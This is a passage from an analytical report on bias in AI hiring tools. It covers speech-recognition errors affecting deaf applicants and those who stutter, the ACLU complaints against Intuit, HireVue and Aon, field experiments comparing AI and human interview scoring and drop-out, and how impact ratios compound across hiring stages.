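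The researchers had no measure of job performance, so they couldn't tell whether the people the software rejected would have done worse than those it recommended, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller gaps. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they do. This would provide the missing evidence, but employers would have to interview some people the software would have rejected.

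The data end in December 2022, four months after the assessment firm Harver bought pymetrics, and the models may have changed since. Pymetrics pays for annual audits under a New York City law, including BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023). But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city, in its guidance, appears to tell auditors to merge data from different positions and employers, the method that hid the gaps in the earlier data. A good result in such an audit would therefore not show that the gaps for individual jobs had closed.

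Harver did not respond to Fortune's request for comment in May 2026, and Marketplace, a US radio programme, could not reach pymetrics before publishing its report. Harver does not seem to have answered the findings publicly since. The company had shared the data voluntarily, under an agreement that gave it no veto over the results. The agreement did let it start fixing any problems during a 30-day review and have the paper describe those efforts, but the paper mentions none.

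## What happens to disabled candidates?

Bommasani and colleagues could compare pymetrics applicants by race and sex because many applicants had reported theirs. Comparable data on disability are scarce, partly because US law generally bars employers from asking about disability before making a conditional job offer. The evidence on disabled candidates therefore comes largely from speech recognition tests, the wording of assessment questions, and allegations in a few legal complaints.

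In the table, "documented" means someone has measured the problem or it is visible in the product. "Suspected" means it follows from how the tool works.

| Applicant | How a tool can go wrong | Documented | Suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, answers aloud | Software scores a garbled transcript | Very high transcription error rates | Lower interview scores |
| Stutters | Repetitions distort the transcript, and pauses use up the time | Worse transcription for speech disabilities in general | Lower interview scores |
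| Has a motor impairment | A timed game treats slow hands as slow thinking | | Lower game scores |
| Is blind or has low vision | A game depends on seeing the screen | | Low or missing scores |
| Autistic | Questions or video scoring penalise autistic traits | Questions that resemble diagnostic tests | Lower pass rates |

### How each tool can misread a disability

The strongest evidence concerns deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. In a 2024 study, several speech recognisers had an average word error rate of about 50% on their speech, against roughly 5% for hearing speakers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, cites the study in its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) against the software company Intuit and HireVue.

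In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 words in an answer raise its score. Transcription errors would remove one of those words for the average hearing applicant and ten for the average deaf applicant. If 10% of hearing applicants passed, fewer than 2% of equally able deaf applicants would. Hickman and colleagues' finding that transcription errors barely affected scores offers little reassurance here, because the gap in errors is much larger. If an applicant signs her answers, the software has nothing to transcribe unless an interpreter speaks for her, and then it scores the interpreter's choice of words.

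The ACLU also cites research showing that speech recognition is less accurate for people with speech disabilities, which probably applies to many people who stutter. A recogniser may transcribe each repetition as an extra word, and an AI interviewer may mistake a long pause for the end of an answer. Time limits can hurt candidates who stutter even when the transcript is perfect. Someone who would normally say 300 words in two minutes, but loses a third of the time to stuttering, says only 200, which leaves less room for the examples that earn points.

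Games that measure speed have a similar problem. The software records only a total response time, which combines the time a player needs to decide with the time she needs to move her hand and press a key. Suppose the average player takes 0.5 seconds to decide and 0.2 seconds to press, and total times have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A player with a hand tremor who also decides in 0.5 seconds, but needs 0.4 to press, is two standard deviations slower than average. If times follow a bell curve, about 98% of players beat her, although she decides as fast as the average player.

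A blind applicant may be unable to play some games. When measurements were missing, pymetrics filled in the median, which penalises the applicant less than a zero would but gives the employer no information about them. In its *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), the ACLU wrote that it was unknown whether the consulting firm Aon, or any employer using Aon's game gridChallenge, had analysed the game's effects on disabled people.

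Some hiring tests may disadvantage autistic applicants because of what they ask. Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, asks applicants to rate the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face," according to the legal news site Legal Dive. Difficulty reading faces is closely associated with autism, so an honest answer can lower an autistic applicant's score. Emotify, a test from the vendor Criteria, asks applicants to match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) argues that Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism. The answer key for such a test may also be wrong, given how much actors' expressions varied when they portrayed the same emotion.

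A test of how well people read faces might measure that skill correctly, but most jobs don't need it, so the test will reject autistic people who could do the work. The same objection applies to the reaction-time game for contract readers. The objection to the face-reading test is weaker for a job that consists largely of judging customers' moods, if the employer can show that the score predicts performance in that job.

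The concern about eye contact is more speculative. A model trained on interviewers' ratings could learn to penalise people who look away from the camera, but only if it scores the video, and HireVue's no longer does. Human interviewers notice eye contact too, and Colin Killick of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network says in the ACLU's announcement that employers routinely reject qualified autistic people for avoiding eye contact or small talk.

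Language models that grade transcripts could disadvantage an applicant who mentions her autism diagnosis in an answer. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* describes research by Sam Brandsen at Duke University in which models gave "I have autism" more negative associations than "I am a bank robber". These associations don't establish that a model would give her a lower hiring score.

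### Intuit, HireVue and a deaf employee

The ACLU's complaint concerns D.K., a Pawnee woman who is Deaf and speaks English with a deaf accent. She joined Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, in late 2019. In her first year, a program that checked whether staff followed their scripts gave her low marks. After a meeting with her manager, she learned that the program was not recognizing her speech correctly. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. She later became a team lead supporting about 400 tax associates, and she earned a bonus every year.

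In 2023 an Intuit employee warned the chair of the company's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. A year later she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit sent her a HireVue interview. The invitation listed a contact for technical support but did not mention accommodations. She asked for live captions typed by a trained person. According to the ACLU, Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles instead, but no such option appeared when she started the interview. She relied on Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words.

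Intuit rejected her in August 2024. An email the following month advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

The companies dispute this account. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

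If Friedman is right, errors in speech recognition probably don't explain the rejection. The complaint contains no transcript or score. The ACLU infers from how HireVue's product works that the transcript was probably inaccurate, and D.K. believed the software had written the feedback because of its return address and generic wording. That is weak evidence. But her claim about captions doesn't depend on AI. If a person rated the recording, they may have mistaken the effects of deafness, or of bad captions, for poor communication. Intuit's records of who or what assessed her would settle much of the dispute, but the ACLU says the company gave her only minimal documents when she asked for her personnel file.

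The ACLU filed the complaint in March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. In *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?*, Bussing writes that it was still with the agencies in April 2026 and that she expects a settlement. She also writes that the interview transcripts "were a mess", a stronger claim than the one in the complaint. No outcome appears to have become public since.

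### Aon's personality test and game

In late 2023, the ACLU filed charges with the EEOC against Aon and an employer that used its tests, on behalf of a biracial, autistic applicant. In May 2024 it also asked the FTC to investigate Aon. *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) covers ADEPT-15, gridChallenge and vidAssess-AI, a video interview tool that assesses the same personality traits as ADEPT-15. The ACLU accuses Aon of deceiving employers by marketing its tests as free of bias when they are likely to screen people out by race and disability.

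Aon told Legal Dive that its assessments follow industry best practice and EEOC guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. The other screening matters less if an employer first rejects everyone below a certain score.

The evidence on race is much better than the evidence on disability because it comes from Aon's own studies. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2025) in a later lawsuit, Black test-takers scored about half a standard deviation below White ones in a 2018 sample of 350 people who took gridChallenge. If half the White applicants pass, that gap means about 31% of Black applicants do, an impact ratio of 0.62. The lawyers instead compare the groups' average scores with the four-fifths threshold, but the rule applies to selection rates. They have no comparable figure for disability, and they allege that Aon never studied how its tests affect people with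 autism, depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. If so, neither side has data showing whether the tests are fair to these applicants.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Law360 that vendors tend to ignore disability more than race, gender, ethnicity or age.

The EEOC and the FTC both opened investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Adam S. Forman Quoted in Advocates Say Workplace AI Vendors Ignore Disability*. The FTC does not seem to have announced a result. The EEOC dismissed a charge that a biracial, autistic man had filed in November 2023 and gave him notice of his right to sue, which left the merits for a court to decide. In December 2025 he sued Aon and MarketStar, a sales outsourcing company, in federal court in Illinois. The details match those of the ACLU's earlier case. He wants to represent all Black applicants,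 and all applicants with a diagnosed mental health or cognitive condition, who have gone through Aon's screening since November 2022. The court does not seem to have ruled on the claims yet.

His own account doesn't fit well with the allegation of automatic rejection. He took ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge six days after applying for a sales engineering job, and he also had interviews with a recruiter and several other MarketStar employees. He says the interviews went well, and that he heard nothing after 27 February 2023. The software evidently didn't stop him from reaching a human, though low test scores may still have counted against him at the end.

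In the newest complaint, filed with California's Civil Rights Department on 6 October 2026, the ACLU alleges that the Emotify test may exclude autistic applicants. It also argues that the test amounts to a medical examination, which employers may not require before a conditional offer. The ACLU can make this second argument without statistics on who passes, because it depends on how closely the questions resemble a diagnostic test.

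### Why impact ratios work badly for disability

To calculate an impact ratio, an employer needs a record of who belongs to each group, and most employers don't have that record for disability. Even with complete records, there would often be too few applicants with any one disability for the ratio to be reliable. Suppose 60% of hearing applicants pass an interview, and one of four deaf applicants does. The ratio is 0.42, far below the 0.8 threshold. But if deaf applicants had the same 60% chance of passing, one or none of the four would pass about 18% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of bias.

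Combining all disabilities gives a larger sample but, like pooling jobs, can hide the problem entirely. Suppose 100 disabled people apply, five of them deaf, and the software fails all five but passes 57 of the other 95 (60%). If non-disabled applicants also pass at 60%, the combined impact ratio is 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95, which looks excellent even though no deaf applicant passed. There is no reason to expect a wheelchair user with a clear voice to share a deaf applicant's difficulties with speech recognition, so an average across both groups is not very informative.

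The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits selection criteria that screen out an individual because of a disability, unless they are job-related and necessary for the business. Employers must also give tests in a way that measures an applicant's skills and not her impairment, a requirement that addresses something close to measurement bias in one person's test. They must also provide reasonable accommodation, meaning a change that lets her compete. An employer that refuses a deaf applicant captions can break the law even if deaf people pass at the same rate as everyone else.

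Plaintiffs can still use group statistics under the ADA, as the lawsuit against Aon tries to do, but they can expect less government help. A 2025 executive order directs the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order does not affect private lawsuits, as Creel and Rynarzewska point out in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*. The EEOC still pursues individual failures to accommodate. In October 2026 it accused UPS of dropping a deaf applicant who needed an interpreter, though that case did not involve AI (Romero, 2026, *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter*).

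A plaintiff may also have to explain how the software could have detected the disability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over software that screens applications, the court dropped the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because he had not explained this, according to HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. This is easier to explain for interviews, since a deaf accent or a stutter is audible in the recording.

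### What accommodation involves, and why people don't ask

The right accommodation depends on which part of the process fails. Captions would have helped D.K. understand the questions, but they would not have corrected any errors in a transcript of her answers. If software was scoring that transcript, she would also have needed to type her answers or have a person assess them. More time helps an applicant who stutters finish an answer, but it does not help an applicant with a tremor if the game scores speed. That applicant needs a different test or no test.

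Human review is the most flexible option, but it works only if the reviewer knows what to disregard. A recruiter who sees the software's low score while watching a deaf applicant's interview may just go along with the score. Switching everyone to text would help many deaf applicants and people who stutter, but it would put some people with dyslexia at a disadvantage.

In May 2022, US agencies issued guidance for employers, quoted in LFLegal's *In 2022 US Government Agencies Warned about Artificial Intelligence Hiring Tech* (2022). The Justice Department's examples included telling applicants what technology will evaluate them and how, so they can decide whether to request a change. The EEOC warned that if an applicant tells a vendor that a medical condition makes a test difficult, that counts as a request. The employer is probably responsible if the vendor ignores it, even if nobody tells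 the employer. The EEOC removed its guidance from its website in early 2025, but the ADA did not change.

Asking for an accommodation is still risky for the applicant, because a request usually reveals a disability that the employer was not allowed to ask about. Suppose she thinks an accommodation would raise her chance of passing from 10% to 15%, but fears that one recruiter in three would reject her for asking. Her chance is then two-thirds of 15%, or 10%, so she gains nothing. D.K. had performed well at Intuit for years and knew how to request captions there, whereas an outside applicant would have had only the technical support address. Even so, she was afraid that asking the company to waive the interview would hurt her chances of promotion.

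Many applicants can't judge whether they need to ask for an accommodation. An autistic applicant may learn only during a personality test that it includes questions about reading faces, and a deaf applicant usually can't see the transcript of her answers. No interviewer is present to notice a problem. Employers could avoid much of this by letting every applicant choose between speaking and typing, or between a game and another test, without giving a reason. They would then have to check that the formats produce comparable scores.

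## Are AI interviews fairer than human ones, and who drops out?

An employer that stops using interview software usually has to replace it with a person, who can be biased too. For an applicant, the important question is whether a human interviewer would have treated her better. The best evidence comes from two field experiments with real applicants. In one, Avery and colleagues had software and professional recruiters score the same recorded interviews. In the other, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) randomly assigned applicants to an AI or human interviewer. But score comparisons include only people who finish the interview, and many applicants quit when they learn what the next step is.

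### The same interviews, scored by software and by people

Avery and colleagues received 3,296 applications for three jobs as a programmer, web designer and content creator. Their comparison covers 1,019 applicants who completed a one-way interview. An unnamed recruitment platform scored the transcripts with its standard software. Four experienced evaluators from a recruitment firm watched or listened to the recordings. They used the same scoring guide and didn't know that software was scoring the same people.

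On 100 interviews that all four evaluators rated, their scores correlated with one another at 0.66. The human scores correlated with the software's at only 0.43, so the two often ranked people differently.

In the table, "minority" means Black, Hispanic, Native American or Pacific Islander, though nearly all the minority applicants were Black or Hispanic. The comparison group is mostly White and Asian. The impact ratios are calculated using the make-up of the whole pool, which was 58.8% male and 32.4% minority.

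| | Software | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score minus men's | +0.25 standard deviations | −0.11 |
| Minority applicants' average minus others' | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| Men's share of the top quarter | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Minority share of the top quarter | 37.4% | 30.3% |
| Impact ratio by sex, top quarter | 0.65 (men lower) | 0.84 (women lower) |
| Impact ratio by race, top quarter | 0.80 (others lower) | 0.91 (minority applicants lower) |

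The software would produce a more diverse shortlist, which many technology employers want, but that doesn't make its scoring fairer. It favors women by more than twice as much as the evaluators favor men. If an employer passed the software's top quarter, the pass rate for men would fall well short of the four-fifths rule (z is about 3.9). The evaluators' top quarter meets the rule for women, and its smaller gap could be chance (z is about 1.6).

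Avery and colleagues also compare the top tenth of applicants, but this comparison is misleading because the evaluators gave so many people the same score that their "top tenth" contains about a quarter of all applicants. Men are 42.2% of the software's list and 62.9% of the evaluators', which makes the difference look even bigger.

Part of the software's gender gap comes from differences between the men and women who applied. After adjustment for applicants' background characteristics, men scored 0.10 points below women on the software's five-point scale, down from 0.19. The evaluators' gap in favour of men fell from 0.11 to 0.09 points. Neither adjusted gender gap is significant at the 5% level. The racial gaps barely changed. After adjustment, the software scored minority applicants 0.12 points higher than others, while the evaluators scored them 0.14 points lower.

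So the software and the evaluators were about equally far from zero, in opposite directions. The right answer may not be zero, since one group in this pool may really have interviewed better. For example, women were less likely to finish the interview, so those who did may have been unusually keen or well prepared.

The experiment also can't show how much of the disagreement between the software and the evaluators arose because they judged different material. The software had only the applicant's words, while the evaluators also heard the voice and, in nearly half the interviews, saw the face. An evaluator who marks a woman down for how she sounds might not do so when reading a transcript, but a good evaluator may also pick up something useful from an applicant's delivery that a transcript would miss. Having the same evaluators score some transcripts would have shown how much the format mattered.

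The software learned from ratings by human experts, so this is partly a disagreement between the vendor's raters and four evaluators at one firm. Other recruiters' ratings might show a larger gender gap than these four evaluators' ratings did, or none.

### Which scores predicted later success?

To check the scores against something outside the interview, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year after they applied and found profiles for roughly 80%. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

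| Outcome | Software's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| Now employed (applicants who had been unemployed) | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The software's scores did better on all three outcomes, but the evidence for their lead is weaker than it looks in the table. In models that included both scores, the difference was significant only at the 10% level for new jobs and for leaving unemployment. It was clear for senior titles, but the researchers had not listed that outcome in their plan before the study, and a senior title often reflects the career an applicant already had. The link between the software's scores and seniority also weakened after the researchers adjusted for experience and other characteristics.

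Neither the software's scores nor the human scores strongly predict who found a new job or role. If scores follow a bell curve, about 50% of the people in the upper half of the software's ranking did, compared with 38% in the lower half. For the human scores, the figures would be 47% and 41%.

Getting a new job within a year is also a rough measure of quality. It counts a move to a worse job as a success and staying in a good one as a failure. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used this platform, so some applicants probably met the same software again when they applied elsewhere. If it scored them highly again, its scores would predict new jobs partly because they helped decide who got them.

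The LinkedIn data also allow a test for differential prediction. If the software scored women too high, men should do better afterwards than women with the same score. Avery and colleagues report that the scores predicted new jobs equally well for men and women, but they tested only whether an extra point went with the same increase in the chance of a new job for both sexes. Their regression also implies that a man with an average software score was about 6 percentage points more likely to find a new job or role than a woman with the same score. For the human scores, the gap was about 3 percentage points.

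With about 800 people, chance alone could easily produce a 6-point difference, so this is only a hint that the software overrated women. Even a difference too large to be chance would be hard to interpret. If other employers favoured men, men would find jobs more easily than women with the same score, even if the scores were accurate.

Avery and colleagues attribute the evaluators' weaker predictions to three habits. One is anchoring, or letting the first answer influence how they rate the rest. The evaluators' ratings of the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their ratings of each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the software. Some correlation is expected, since people who answer one question well often answer the next one well. But the evaluators' later ratings added almost nothing to predictions of who found a new job, which suggests that the evaluators were mostly repeating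 a first impression.

The evaluators' scores also drifted upwards over the working day, and those given later were less predictive. Their third habit was bunching scores together, with nearly half falling between 3 and 4. The paper describes the software's scores as more spread out, but its regressions imply that the original scores had a standard deviation of about 1.0 points for the evaluators and 0.75 for the software. The evaluators used a wide range but gave many applicants identical scores.

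These habits can make human scores noisier, but they don't explain why the evaluators rated women lower. The evaluators scored the interviews in random order, so fatigue should have affected men and women equally. Fatigue could cause a group difference if an employer reviewed internal candidates in the morning and everyone else in the afternoon, for example.

### When AI asks the questions and people decide

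Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for US and European companies. They randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let another 13,396 applicants choose between the two. The AI interviewed applicants by phone, disclosed that it was an AI, and used the same question guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and made the hiring decisions. The experiment therefore compares AI and human interviewers, unlike Avery and colleagues' study, which compared AI and human scoring of answers.

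Applicants in the AI group were more likely than those in the human group to receive an offer (9.73% against 8.70%), and to start the job and still be there a month later (5.42% against 4.62%). The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to unsuitable people, at least in these jobs. Zhao and Wei warn that the result comes from a single provider, labour market and type of job, which limits how far it applies elsewhere.

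In a survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by AI said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* presents this as a sign that the AI interviewers avoided some biases.

That reads too much into a few answers. The percentages correspond to 62 of 1,880 people in the AI group and 22 of 368 in the human group. If two fewer people in the human group had reported discrimination, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the researchers' own test. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. The researchers also compared the groups on about a dozen questions, so one or two differences this large could arise by chance. The two groups gave similar ratings when asked directly how fair the interview was.

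The survey also measured how applicants felt, which may not reflect how recruiters treated them. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* reports that there was no evidence that the human recruiters discriminated, and that many candidates, especially women, said they felt less judged and less anxious with the AI. In the 2025 paper's survey, however, applicants in the two groups gave nearly identical ratings for stress and comfort. Applicants who expect discrimination may not apply again, so their feelings still matter. But to show that AI interviewers are fairer, researchers would need to compare how equally able men and women fared under each kind of interviewer.

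In human-led interviews, applicants who often gave short signals of attention or agreement, or who asked more questions, were less likely to get an offer. Applicants did both less often with the AI interviewer. If these habits have little to do with the job, an AI interviewer may keep them from counting against some applicants. But it might also remove useful evidence about how someone talks to customers.

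At the sites where applicants came in person, recruiters also gave interview scores less weight when an AI had done the interview. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.1 points when a recruiter had done the interview. The effect of an English test rose from 10.8 points with recruiter interviews to 13.6 with AI interviews. Switching to an AI interviewer can therefore give another test more influence over who gets hired, so an employer should check that test for bias as well.

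Two kinds of failure affected only the AI interviews. In 7% of them the system had technical difficulties, and in 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. Speech recognition works better for some accents than others, so it would be important to know who was in that 7%. The 5% is a minimum for the number of people put off by AI, since it includes only those who got as far as an interview.

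The partner firm had no role in the analysis. In August 2025, after the experiment, Jabarian became the firm's unpaid Chief AI Economist, which is relevant to his later comments on the results.

### Who never gets a score

Avery and colleagues ran their drop-out experiment before any scoring took place. They told all the applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly assigned each a next step. Some only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Others were invited to a live Zoom interview or to a one-way audio or video interview, with the one-way invitations specifying whether software or people would score it.

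| Next step | People invited | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
| Live online interview | 94 | 68% |
| One-way audio, scored by people | 653 | 44% |
| One-way audio, scored by software | 643 | about 42% |
| One-way video, scored by people | 598 | about 39% |
| One-way video, scored by software | 641 | about 36% |

Overall, 40% of the people invited to a one-way interview completed it, compared with the 85% who clicked a link. That 45-point gap overstates the effect of the one-way format, since any interview takes more effort than a click. The live interview is a better comparison. It included only 94 people, so its true completion rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 77%, but even 59% is well above 40%.

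Most of the dropout comes from the interview format rather than from AI scoring. Telling applicants that software would score them lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be due to chance, while asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6 points.

Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview. If 42% of men and 37% of women finished, women's completion rate was about 0.88 times men's. Women in the group that only had to click a link were at least as likely as men to continue, so a general loss of interest doesn't explain the gap. Compared with that group, the one-way interview lowered women's completion by about 7 percentage points more than men's (p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). There was no similar difference by race.

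The gap between men and women was about the same whether people or software would do the scoring, so the experiment gives no sign that women avoid AI scoring in particular. The gap was also similar for audio and video interviews. The live interview group was too small to compare men and women, so employers can't assume that replacing one-way interviews with live ones would close the gap.

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026) reports an online experiment with a contrasting result on AI scoring. Participants prepared written applications and decided whether to submit them to a person, a language model or a combination of the two. Involving a language model, even alongside a human, lowered application rates, and more so for women than for men. Participants made a decision for each kind of evaluation, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. In the field experiment,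 each person received one invitation, as real applicants do, so its result is probably a better guide to how people behave after applying. The online result may be more informative about whether they apply at all.

Drop-out was higher still in the study by Aka and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the vendor, micro1. They invited 25,536 applicants for a junior programming job to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and 75% did not complete it. The comparison group had no extra step after applying, so nobody knows how many would have left anyway. Applicants who didn't complete the interview stayed in the system, but in practice recruiters considered only those who did.

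Women were more likely to drop out here too, but by only 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. About a quarter of applicants finished, so women's completion rate was roughly 0.95 times men's, a much smaller gap than in Avery and colleagues' experiment. The researchers inferred gender from names, and any misclassification would make a real difference look somewhat smaller. Each additional year of experience raised the chance of dropping out by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Together, the observed characteristics, including education, age and resume score, explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

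### Do the best applicants stay?

In Avery and colleagues' experiment, well-qualified applicants dropped out about as readily as everyone else, so employers may be losing people they would want to keep. Among applicants in the top tenth by resume score, 92% clicked the link and 44% finished a one-way interview. Among the most experienced tenth, 89% clicked and 36% finished. Aka and colleagues also found that applicants a model predicted would pass the AI interview were no more likely to complete it than similar applicants it predicted would fail.

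Aka and colleagues think that completing the AI interview mainly reflects motivation. Five months later, 22.4% of the people who had completed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16.0% of those who hadn't. Even among those who completed it and failed, 21.1% listed a new job. This fits their explanation, but people who finish an optional task may also be more likely to keep their LinkedIn profiles up to date.

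Whether applicants finish an AI interview could depend as much on free time as on motivation. A parent or someone with two jobs may want the position just as much but not have a quiet 40 minutes. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent 4,170 hours on the interviews while recruiters saved about 78, which is roughly 53 applicant hours for each recruiter hour saved. If an employer treats completion as a sign of motivation, it will also favour people who have more free time.

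People who do finish may benefit, particularly if their resumes are weak. In the same experiment, recruiters chose 35 finalists with the help of the AI interview and 35 without it. A hiring manager who didn't know which were which passed 19 (54%) of those chosen with the AI interview and 12 (34%) of those chosen without it. In a separate experiment, all 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the results. The finalists those recruiters chose passed 46% of the time, compared with 29% for finalists chosen by the other recruiters.

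Both experiments compare an AI interview plus a resume with a resume alone. They are decent evidence that the interview adds information, although they had only 210 finalists in total. They don't test whether an AI interview is better or fairer than a human interview at the same stage.

When the researchers ranked candidates by AI score instead of resume score, those who rose most were younger than those who fell most (24.2 years old on average, compared with 27.0) and had about half as much experience. This is partly because a person with a top resume can only move down. But employers should check how such a tool affects older applicants before adopting it, because a system that helps newcomers can easily put experienced people at a disadvantage.

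The AI interview can also make an applicant look dishonest. About 21% of those who completed it had listed at least one required skill that the software then rated "Not Familiar", which Aka and colleagues treat as misreporting. The expert who checked 60 of the interviews was harsher than the software in all seven cases where they disagreed. But the expert worked from transcripts, so a transcription error could have misled both. If the software transcribes an applicant's accent badly, a low rating might make a true claim on her resume look false.

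### Why people leave, and whether a choice helps

Avery and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why one-way interviews put people off, using 606 people whose skills matched the advertised jobs. Each imagined being invited to either a one-way video interview or a live one, then rated how likely they were to complete it from 0 to 10. The average was 8.01 for the one-way interview and 8.77 for the live one.

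People who imagined a one-way interview expected more competition than those who imagined a live one, because they thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants rather than 21%. They also rated the process as less fair, at 6.64 out of 10 against 7.84. Based on the paper's regression, perceived fairness accounts for about 0.46 of the 0.76-point gap in likelihood of completion, and expected competition for about 0.15. Attitudes to technology did not significantly predict people's answers.

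These associations come from answers to a hypothetical question, so they don't prove that perceived unfairness makes people quit. They also do little to explain why women quit more often than men. Perceived fairness was somewhat more strongly related to women's willingness to finish than to men's, but the difference could be due to chance.

Competition is easier to test, because the researchers could tell people what share of applicants the employer had invited. People told 3% rated their likelihood of completing at 8.48, compared with 6.49 for those told 75%. Avery and colleagues therefore advise employers to invite fewer people and tell them so, but this would shift more of the selection to the resume screen.

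Another option is to let applicants choose their interviewer. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of applicants given the choice picked the AI, perhaps largely because it was available at any time, including straight after the invitation. Applicants who chose the AI scored lower on average than those who chose a person, with 3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6 on the language test and 47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100 on the analytical test.

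That difference is small, but it means that employers can learn something about applicants from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used the experiment's data to model the effects on hiring. If employers ignore the choice, they hire more people, which benefits workers but makes employers' decisions somewhat less accurate. If employers take it into account, weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment, even when they know that employers will consider their choice.

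These results come from a model and concern weaker and stronger applicants, not groups by race or sex. But the same problem could arise for a deaf applicant who chooses to type, or for someone with a strong accent who avoids the AI because it misunderstands her. If recruiters learn to associate that choice with weak candidates, it will count against these applicants whatever their ability. Employers can reduce the risk by hiding the choice from the people who make hiring decisions. In the remote part of the experiment, recruiters could see who had conducted the interview, but not whether the applicant had chosen that interviewer.

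### Does the interviewer's appearance matter?

Some AI interviewers have a lifelike face, which can also affect how welcome applicants feel. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 people took part in a simulated interview with a realistic video avatar that was Black or White and male or female. The avatar matched the participant's race, gender, both or neither. Everyone then received the same scripted rejection, regardless of the avatar's appearance.

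Participants who had an avatar of a different race perceived more ethnic bias, and webcam eye tracking showed that they also looked at its face more. Trust after the interview was high in every condition. People who shared only their race or only their gender with the avatar judged the process less fair than those who shared both or neither.

There is no obvious reason why sharing one trait would be worse than sharing none, and the study had only about 54 people per condition, so the result needs repeating before anyone designs a product around it. Lau and colleagues cite an earlier study of pre-recorded interviews in which the avatar's race and gender had no overall effect on perceived fairness. The finding about racial mismatch is more plausible, because people often suspect bias when someone of another race rejects them.

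This experiment doesn't show that an avatar changes an applicant's score or makes people quit. But perceived fairness was the strongest predictor of drop-out in Avery and colleagues' hypothetical invitations, so a vendor that adds a face should check whether some groups drop out more often. Applicants rated the phone interviews in the Philippines, which had no face, about as highly as interviews with people, but found them less natural.

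## Does bias at one stage add to bias at the next?

Bias builds up when the same group does worse at each stage, even if no single stage looks bad. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a bank that uses a resume screen, a hiring game and a scored interview. Each stage passes 50% of the group A applicants who reach it and 42.5% of those from group B. The impact ratio is 0.85 at each stage, which meets the four-fifths rule. But 125 people from group A and only 77 from group B pass all three stages, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.61.

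The ratios multiply because each stage passes a share of the people who are left. If $s_{A,k}$ is the share of group A's remaining applicants who pass stage $k$, and $s_{B,k}$ is the same for group B, then

$$\text{overall ratio} = \frac{s_{B,1}}{s_{A,1}} \times \frac{s_{B,2}}{s_{A,2}} \times \frac{s_{B,3}}{s_{A,3}} = 0.85^3 \approx 0.61$$

To keep the overall ratio at 0.80, each of three equal stages would need a ratio of about 0.93.

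Multiplying published impact ratios can give the wrong overall ratio, because the group with the lower pass rate may change from stage to stage. If the game passes group B at 0.85 times group A's rate and the interview passes group A at 0.85 times group B's rate, both stages have an impact ratio of 0.85, but the two groups have the same overall pass rate.

Dropping out counts as a stage too. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, women completed the one-way interview at about 0.88 times men's rate. Among those who finished, women reached the human evaluators' top quarter at 0.84 times men's rate. Both ratios are above 0.80, but the combined ratio, counted from the invitation, is 0.74. The gap at the evaluators' stage could be due to chance, but an analysis of only people with scores would miss the drop-out gap.

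### How a resume screen can hide a biased interview

Suppose each group has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants. The resume screen is harder on group B, and so is the interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass the resume screen | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
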